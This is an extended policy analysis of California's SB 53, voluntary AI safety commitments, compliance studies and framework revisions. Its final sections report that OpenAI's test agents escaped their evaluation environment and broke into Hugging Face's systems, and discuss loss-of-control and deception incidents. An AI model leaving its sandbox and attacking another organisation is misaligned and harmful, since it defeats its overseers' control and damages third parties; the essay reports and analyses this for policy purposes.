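Some of the objections were out of date by the time Newsom signed the bill. The Consumer Technology Association's main specific complaint was about an audit requirement that legislators later removed. The Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the threshold in the July text was based on the number of computing operations. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments.

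Think tanks wary of regulation disagree among themselves in much the same way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, his colleague Lyons (2026) opposes making companies submit new models for government approval, which he expects to do little for security and a good deal of harm to innovation and competition. These positions are compatible, since a company that has to publish a report can still release its model without waiting for permission.

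Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, also rejects licensing, because it would concentrate too much power in one body. But Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work either. Another AEI writer, Howell (2026), makes a purer case for self-regulation in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* Howell wants AI leaders to find solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians.

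### Secrets that help rivals and attackers

A company that publishes how it tests its models may save a competitor months of work, and if it also publishes how it protects its weights, it may help someone steal them. The CalChamber coalition compared such disclosure to a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online. The Business Software Alliance feared that detailed accounts of developers' risk assessments and safeguards would become a roadmap for bad actors.

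The July bill let companies redact sensitive passages, but the Chamber of Progress pointed out that they would have to explain the redactions, and that the explanations could reveal sensitive information. If a company states that it removed a paragraph about a weakness in its filter for biology questions, an attacker learns which filter to target.

The reply is that these dangers depend on how detailed the disclosures are. The CalChamber coalition itself quoted a passage from the California Report saying that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities. The final text mostly requires general details. It also requires a company to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows, so the company in the example could describe the missing paragraph more vaguely.

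Even after the amendments, the confidential summaries that California's Office of Emergency Services receives may describe models the public has never seen. The coalition warned that criminals and foreign governments might try to steal these summaries. A voluntary system needs no central store of them, so it does not depend on a state emergency office's ability to protect them.

### Rules for practices that companies are still inventing

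The forecaster and policy analyst Peter Wildeford gives a qualified defence of pledges in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote at the Paris summit in February 2025. He argues that legislators find it hard to write good rules for harms that researchers have barely studied, and that a voluntary trial can show whether a practice is workable before the law requires it. He also points out that a law prescribing today's test methods could oblige companies to keep using them after better ones appear.

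He cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. It requires US agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Full reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. He also suggests that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, but very demanding standards have slowed their introduction.

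However, both examples concern permits. An environmental review delays a project because nobody can build until the review is finished, whereas a developer in California can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. A bad reporting rule wastes time and may mislead readers, but it can't block a useful product for years.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) responds to the charge that the state laws are premature by repeating the California Report's argument that disclosure produces the evidence for better rules. Cuéllar co-led that report and co-wrote this paper, so the response comes partly from someone who helped devise the approach. The statute does support the argument here, since it leaves tests and thresholds to the companies.

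The argument is stronger against the definitions, which the law does fix. The CalChamber coalition objected that the number of operations used in training is a weak indicator of what a model can do, and that a threshold based on it could soon be obsolete. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state, international and voluntary rules by CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

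The opponents themselves made these definitions harder to update. The July bill would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer by regulation. The coalition called for adaptable rules but objected to this power, partly because it thought elected legislators should decide whom the law covers. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

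Audits raise the same problem of timing. The Business Software Alliance argued that auditors had no agreed standards and that companies had no established way to choose a competent auditor. Staff of the California State Assembly replied that government can help to create a market that serves the public, and that a start date of 2030 would give auditors time to prepare. California then dropped the audit requirement, but Illinois will require audits from 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The endorsement shows that one of the alliance's best-known members is willing to be audited, but competent auditors may still not exist by 2028.

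Other critics would rather regulate what people do with AI than how companies develop it. The Business Software Alliance noted that the same model may help run critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe, and that these uses call for different safeguards. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) considers rules on domestic uses broadly feasible but finds that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of frontier development. However, rules on use would miss some risks that SB 53 covers, such as a model escaping its developer's control before release, when no hospital or bank has used it and no regulator of those industries is responsible. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) treats the two approaches as complements, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing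 frontier models.

### Legal exposure and candour

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation, but a large developer in California that violates its published framework also risks a penalty. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to remove from it any promise that the law doesn't require.

Suppose a company's framework contains 20 specific promises, such as repeating a certain test every month, and the company has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With five promises, it is about 10%. The company can cut this risk by more than two-thirds by promising less, even if it does the same safety work.

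The CalChamber coalition worried that a published framework would tie a developer to one safeguard after it had found a better one. The law addresses this by letting companies change their frameworks and explain why within 30 days. The coalition also asked legislators to punish false statements only when a company made them intentionally or recklessly. The law only partly meets this request, because its good-faith exception covers what a company says about its risks and compliance but does not protect a company that accidentally breaks a promise in its framework.

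Voluntary promises carry legal risk as well. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford counts this in favour of pledges, because a practice that begins as a voluntary commitment can become the industry's standard of care. But a company that expects its pledges to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to make them vague even without a mandate, though a mandate increases that pressure.

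So far, California's SB 53 does not seem to have stopped companies from publishing bad news. By late August 2026, nearly eight months after the law took effect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all announced, within a few weeks of one another, serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The law's incident rules probably did not require most of these announcements, since most of the reportable categories depend on actual harm. Defenders of voluntary disclosure can fairly cite the announcements as evidence that it works, though nobody outside the companies can say what went unannounced.

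### Fixed costs and established companies

A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% at a start-up that earns $10 million. In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would discourage small businesses and start-ups from using open-source models to compete with larger companies. The Chamber of Progress similarly argued that SB 53 would divert small companies' resources from innovation to paperwork.

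The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, answered that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies. This was a slight overstatement, because smaller frontier developers still have light reporting duties. But few start-ups will ever reach the computing threshold. According to the July bill's findings, training a model of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so any company that can train one can afford to produce a one-page report.

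The CalChamber coalition made the opposite complaint, that the bill left out small developers whose models could be just as dangerous, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators could not satisfy both complaints, since meeting one required more exemptions and meeting the other required fewer. They sided with the small companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which also meant lighter duties for some developers that may be building powerful models.

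The incumbency argument is more persuasive for open models, which outsiders can download and alter. If the original developer were responsible for every altered copy, it might stop releasing its models, and the start-ups that build on them would suffer even though the law didn't apply to them. In September the coalition was still asking for a clear statement that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model.

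### Forced statements about contested risks

In the United States, mandates also face a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Courts give legislators the most room when a required statement is factual and uncontroversial, such as a list of ingredients. Experts disagree about whether an AI model might escape human control. A developer that considers the idea far-fetched could argue that a law requiring it to publish an assessment of that risk forces it to treat the idea as serious. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a related argument against a California law that made social-media companies report on how they moderated contested kinds of content.

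The letters against SB 53 from the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association don't mention free speech, and neither do the long extracts from other opponents' letters that Assembly staff reprinted. That doesn't make the free-speech objection weak, since trade associations write to legislators mainly about policy and can leave constitutional claims for court.

A defender of the law can answer that it mostly requires companies to report facts about their own conduct. A model's release date, its supported languages and a description of the tests a company ran are all plainly factual. The law also lets a developer say that it considers a risk negligible and explain why. The summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment is harder to defend as pure fact, because it reports a judgement about what might happen, and because the state, not the company, chose the phrase "catastrophic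 risk".

### Agreed in months and easy to revise

Voluntary commitments can produce results faster than legislation. The White House commitments came less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Seoul commitments produced results within nine months. In Paris, Wildeford counted new safety frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Business groups also cited the White House commitments in a California Chamber of Commerce *Floor Alert* (2024) against SB 1047, as part of the national approach they preferred to state legislation.

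Legislation can sometimes move faster. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after Senator Wiener added the reporting duties to it. But the legislature could work this quickly partly because companies had already written frameworks and system cards for it to copy. This supports Wildeford's main claim, that pledges are a normal stage on the way to law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before federal regulators required similar ones. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, takes a similar view of AI rules, listing the White House commitments and the three state laws together as building blocks for national rules.

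Some advocates see voluntary reporting as more than a temporary stage. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that voluntary approaches can adapt more easily than binding ones as technology changes. It cites the reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct, which 20 organisations in seven countries used in its first year. The post carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

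The post's first precedent is the internet, whose technical standards spread through voluntary coordination. But a computer that ignores those standards can't exchange data with the others, so its owner has an immediate reason to follow them. An AI company that doesn't report loses nothing comparable, and its model works just as well. The second precedent is large financial institutions, which disclose their risks in a standard form. But regulators require most of those disclosures, so this precedent supports a common template more than it supports making the template voluntary.

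Wildeford doubts that AI can follow aviation's path for long. Airlines and regulators had decades to develop their standards, while AI capabilities improve greatly within two or three years. Other industries could also learn from disasters. In 1911 a dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to legislate afterwards. He concludes that pledges are a good start but that governments will soon need stronger measures. Until then, he writes, pledges work only if governments and the public pay attention.

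## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can replace law, even for a few years, only if companies keep them. Researchers have compared several of the best-known pledges with what the companies later published. The largest developers did most of what they had promised, but many other signatories did much less. Every developer that has revised its safety framework has weakened some part of it. Nobody has yet shown how much of the good conduct resulted from the pledges.

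### Scoring the White House commitments

Eight more companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. For example, the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children became four indicators.

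The researchers then searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that a company had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

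| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Test models internally and externally | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
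| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study's summary and detailed score sheet don't match. The summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the score sheet gives 23%, with ten at zero. They differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has all three points on the score sheet and none in the summary. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that showed how they protect their model weights.

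A company that scored zero on security may still have had good security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, promised publication. For the other seven, a zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so. A company that kept every promise but documented only half of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept half and documented them all. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

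The score for public reporting is therefore the fairest test of whether companies kept their commitments. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations.

Some of the scores are too generous. Half of the signatories received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, even though they did not make models that produce either. Without those points, the overall average would be 50%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

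### The companies that matter most

The average includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not at the frontier, and some of the promises hardly applied to them. For example, a pledge to protect the weights of a powerful new model means little from a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

The companies that train the most capable models did considerably better. Six signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and none scored below 67%. This is probably the best quantitative evidence for voluntary commitments, since these six include most of the American developers that legislators have in mind.

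Wang and colleagues scored each company once, with no score from before the pledge and no comparison with companies that never signed, so their study can't show whether the pledge improved companies' conduct or companies promised what they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

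### Two late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April Google published a short card, which the policy analyst Peter Wildeford called sparse.

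In an August 2025 open letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google answered that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Both sides had a case, because neither pledge set a deadline for publishing a report. Google could say that it had published one, while its critics could argue that a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for three weeks. California's law has since mostly settled the question by requiring the report at deployment. A company could probably no longer delay its report by calling a public release "experimental".

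Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own deadline for finishing a safety framework. It had promised in Seoul to publish one before the Paris summit, and on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, it published a draft. The draft covered only future models not yet in development, and xAI said in it that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the deadline of 10 May passed without any public acknowledgement from xAI. The company published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. By then it had released a new flagship model, Grok 4, with only the draft in place.

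Both companies eventually published their documents, and neither faced a penalty for publishing late. Pressure from journalists and campaigners who noticed the delays may have helped, but it couldn't make either company meet a deadline.

### Frameworks before the law

The first companies to write safety frameworks did so when no law required them. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The five new frameworks that Wildeford counted at the Paris summit also came before the EU's and California's requirements took effect.

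The Seoul pledge seems to have had some effect, since several companies that had gone years without a framework published one shortly before the agreed deadline. They may also have expected legislation and wanted to influence it, since the EU had already passed the AI Act and California had come close to enacting SB 1047. A pledge may work better under the threat of legislation, but no one can tell from the record how companies would have behaved if no legislature had been interested.

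Several signatories did not keep the same pledge. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published a safety framework. At least one of them, Magic, did not sign in Seoul, so at least five of the sixteen signatories have published nothing that Zhu counts as a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, two of the companies without one are France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. By June 2026 they were about 16 months late. Unlike the dispute about Gemini's model card, this finding does not depend on how the pledge is interpreted, because the pledge named both the document and the date.

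### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain one of the most demanding promises in the industry. In the first version, the company committed to pause development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them.

Anthropic weakened this promise in two steps. In the second version of its policy, released in October 2024, the company said that if it could not immediately apply the safeguards for its next level of risk, it would "act promptly" to reduce the danger in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. The policy still required the company to pause training if a model reached certain capabilities before the necessary security was in place.

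In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that requirement too. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic announced this second change and explained it at length. It said it wanted commitments a single company could realistically keep in the current environment, and that it preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher risk levels. It moved the measures it thinks the whole industry needs into a separate set of recommendations. The new version also added some duties, including regular risk reports.

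Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the situation in which it would have had to stop, so it did not technically break the pledge. But outsiders value a promise to pause mainly because it would hold when pausing requires a real sacrifice, and this one did not last until then. The episode suggests that pledges are least durable when keeping them would require the most sacrifice. However, this is one company's decision, and Anthropic kept many less demanding commitments in the same document.

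Its competitors made similar changes. OpenAI's second framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's third version lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that permits release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

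Several of these revisions explicitly mention competitors, which supports the argument that competition weakens voluntary commitments. The revisions are weaker evidence for the state laws as enacted, since none of those laws requires a company to pause. Anthropic praised California's law for preventing companies from quietly retreating from their commitments. Two months later, it publicly gave up its best-known commitment, which the law allows.

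The pause pledge may not have been in the legally enforceable document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that closely follows the wording of California's statute. A company that divides its promises this way can keep the legally required document modest and put its more ambitious promises where regulators cannot enforce them.

### How frameworks change

A reader of Anthropic's announcements would have learned about the second of its two revisions but not the first. To measure how often such omissions occur, Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu followed individual commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each one had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker or disappeared.

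A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would know about it. Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, with 392 material changes between them:

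- the account identified 140 changes (36%) and their direction;
- it pointed to the subject of another 134 (34%) without saying what had changed or in which direction;
- it did not mention the remaining 118 (30%).

The study's headline figure of 64% silent changes combines the last two groups. Microsoft's framework shows why it is debatable to count the middle group as silent. The company used to review the framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" the schedule to match its regulatory obligations, so a reader would know that the schedule had changed but not that reviews had become less frequent.

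Other changes were harder to find. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party testing. It did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure can mislead because it excludes 173 new commitments that companies added. Including them lowers the share to just under half, or 230 of about 480 changes. The frameworks have mostly grown longer and, in many places, less strict. Whether they are weaker overall depends on the value of the additions, which a count of changes doesn't measure.

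Companies were more open about strengthening their commitments than about weakening them. On the headline measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears if only changes with no mention at all count as silent (33% and 30%), so it comes mostly from companies describing weakenings more vaguely.

The method also has limitations. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the documents independently. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, helped with the first round of coding and did the reliability checks. When other models recoded a sample, they agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. The broad pattern therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

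Zhu's preferred remedy is a rule requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with each edit marked, would meet most of that requirement. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. California's requirement to justify changes has not obviously made them easier to spot. The silent share was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, although eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

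### Two indexes with falling or poor scores

Advocates of regulation often cite two broader scorecards as evidence that voluntary transparency is failing. Neither directly measures whether companies keep their promises.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 edition the California Report cited, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

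Much of the fall could come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed, and some of those added disclose little. In 2024 every company submitted a report for the index, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the thirteen themselves. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from the institute behind the index, mentions the new criteria before giving the drop in the average.

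The scores of companies that appeared in both years are more informative, though the stricter indicators affect them too. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which the stricter indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Because the same criteria applied to every company, the large falls for Meta and Mistral suggest that they became less open relative to the others. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

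The Frontier Model Forum's members did well on the White House commitments, but the five that the index scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a company will tend to disclose about as much as its peers do. Some researchers worked on both studies, so the two scorecards are not fully independent.

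The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their broader safety practices. For its summer 2026 grades, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI had 2.28 points and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

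These grades reflect what the experts expect of AI companies more than what the companies promised. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a category. Some indicators cover things a company may never have agreed to do, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute also relies on what companies say about themselves and can't check most of it. A poor grade can show that a company's voluntary practice falls short of what the experts want, even if the company has kept every promise it made.

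### Lessons from the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried self-regulation much earlier, and researchers could test it more rigorously. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. At first, no outside body checked whether they complied, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

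In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether companies in the programme improved their environmental performance faster than companies outside it. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which industrial plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

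King and Lenox found no evidence that members of the programme improved faster than non-members. If anything, members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some may have been more interested in the programme's reputation than in meeting its requirements. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

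The White House and Seoul AI commitments are fairly similar to Responsible Care, in that they also came without penalties or outside checks and companies could use their signatures as evidence of responsibility. The AI pledges may have an advantage because there are few enough frontier developers for journalists and researchers to track each one, as they did with Google and xAI. Hardly anyone outside the chemical industry could have tracked every company in Responsible Care. Responsible Care also seems to have attracted heavier polluters, whereas the early signatories of the White House commitments scored better than the later ones.

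King and Lenox could compare the emissions of Responsible Care members and non-members over the same years because federal law made plants report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined. If they had looked only at members, they could have mistaken any fall in emissions for a success of the programme. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI companies' conduct that covers companies with and without a pledge, before and after the pledges were made. Even with such a measure, the comparison would be difficult because nearly all the leading American developers have signed something.

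## What compulsory reporting has shown so far

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first of the state laws with a record to examine, though much of that record is confidential. Outsiders can now check a company's conduct against the documents it publishes, and one group has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The incident-reporting rules have been less effective. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

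The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts from many countries, judged it too early to assess the effects of such laws. It came out in February, when SB 53 had been in force for about a month. Events since then have shown how the rules work in particular cases, but not whether they have made developers safer. The law took effect for all the large developers in California on the same day, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with.

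### What the state and the public receive

There is no official list of which companies have complied with SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish their frameworks on their own websites but does not set up a register of those developers. It also does not require companies to publish their revenue or the amount of computing they used, although these determine which duties apply. Zhu's collection of frameworks from twelve developers is the closest to an inventory, but it includes any developer with a framework, whether or not SB 53 requires one.

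The effect of requiring transparency reports is hard to separate from what companies already did, because a system card with the required contents counts as a transparency report. If a developer published thorough system cards in 2025 and still does, the cards don't show whether the law changed nothing or stopped the company from cutting them back.

The confidential material goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its online portal accepts incident reports and the periodic summaries of risks from internal use, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of the Cal OES unit that runs the portal. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review developers' reports. Cal OES does not give the number of submissions it has received on that page.

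The first official figures should come in the annual summaries that begin in January 2027. They may be short on detail, because Cal OES has to anonymize the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the office received only two or three reports in the first year, almost any useful description would identify the company.

The Attorney General will publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, also from 2027. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. No incident has to happen first. An employee who thought a test environment was dangerously insecure might have had legal protection for telling the Attorney General,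 even though the company had nothing to report.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 names three of the choices that remain open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Some of the report's contributors now work for organisations affected by the law, including Michael Chen at Cal OES and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but the report is not an independent evaluation.

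### A complaint about one release

In February 2026 The Midas Project, which had tracked xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution had treated it as a "High" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that, at this rating, the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model itself would act against its developer's intentions. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

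OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Before 2026, a dispute like this one over a sentence in a voluntary framework could only embarrass the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, so the meaning of that sentence could now decide whether the developer owes a penalty. But The Midas Project can't take the question to court, because only the Attorney General can sue. OpenAI also wrote the sentence, and its ambiguity gives the company more room to defend itself than precise wording would have.

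### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that several models took part, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

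California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It fell short because of the conditions attached to the four categories of critical safety incident. The main model was unreleased, but that did not exclude the attack, because the definition of a frontier model depends on the computing used to train it, whether or not outsiders can use it. The state's incident form also includes a question about whether an event involved internal use.

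The July incident did not fit the category for model weights, because the models were the intruders and the only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets. A theft of OpenAI's own weights would have counted only if someone had been hurt.

Loss of control is a better description of what happened, because OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in and attacked another company. But this category also requires death or bodily injury, and no one has reported either.

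The agents' conduct fits the category for catastrophic harm, since they evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, but the harm was not large enough to qualify. Stolen data can count towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage because the act defines property to include intangible property, though no account of the attack suggests losses near that amount.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they did so by deception, because a model can escape through a technical flaw without misleading anyone.

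The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not help OpenAI much. The July evaluation measured whether agents could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and asking agents to hack inside a test isn't the same as asking them to deceive OpenAI. The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk. On that point, OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and said it showed capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The officials' conclusion is therefore easy to defend for three of the categories and more debatable for deception.

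Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have chosen the earlier one, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition was also open to dispute, but it covered incidents in which no one had been hurt.

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which starts in January 2027, doesn't have to cover this problem. The review must consider which models and developers fall under the law, but not what counts as a "critical safety incident." The department could presumably comment on that definition anyway.

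### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a second request, for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development so that models can't circumvent a company's internal security controls.

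The word "could" means a developer would have to watch for behaviour that might lead to a breach, while most of SB 53's present categories apply only after a death or an injury. This wording would suit AI agents, since a company that sees an agent probing its test environment may still have time to stop it.

The wording that OpenAI published would require companies to monitor for serious incidents, but it does not specify whether they would have to report them to the state or the public. California could easily add a reporting requirement, but a monitoring rule alone would let companies decide whether to disclose incidents.

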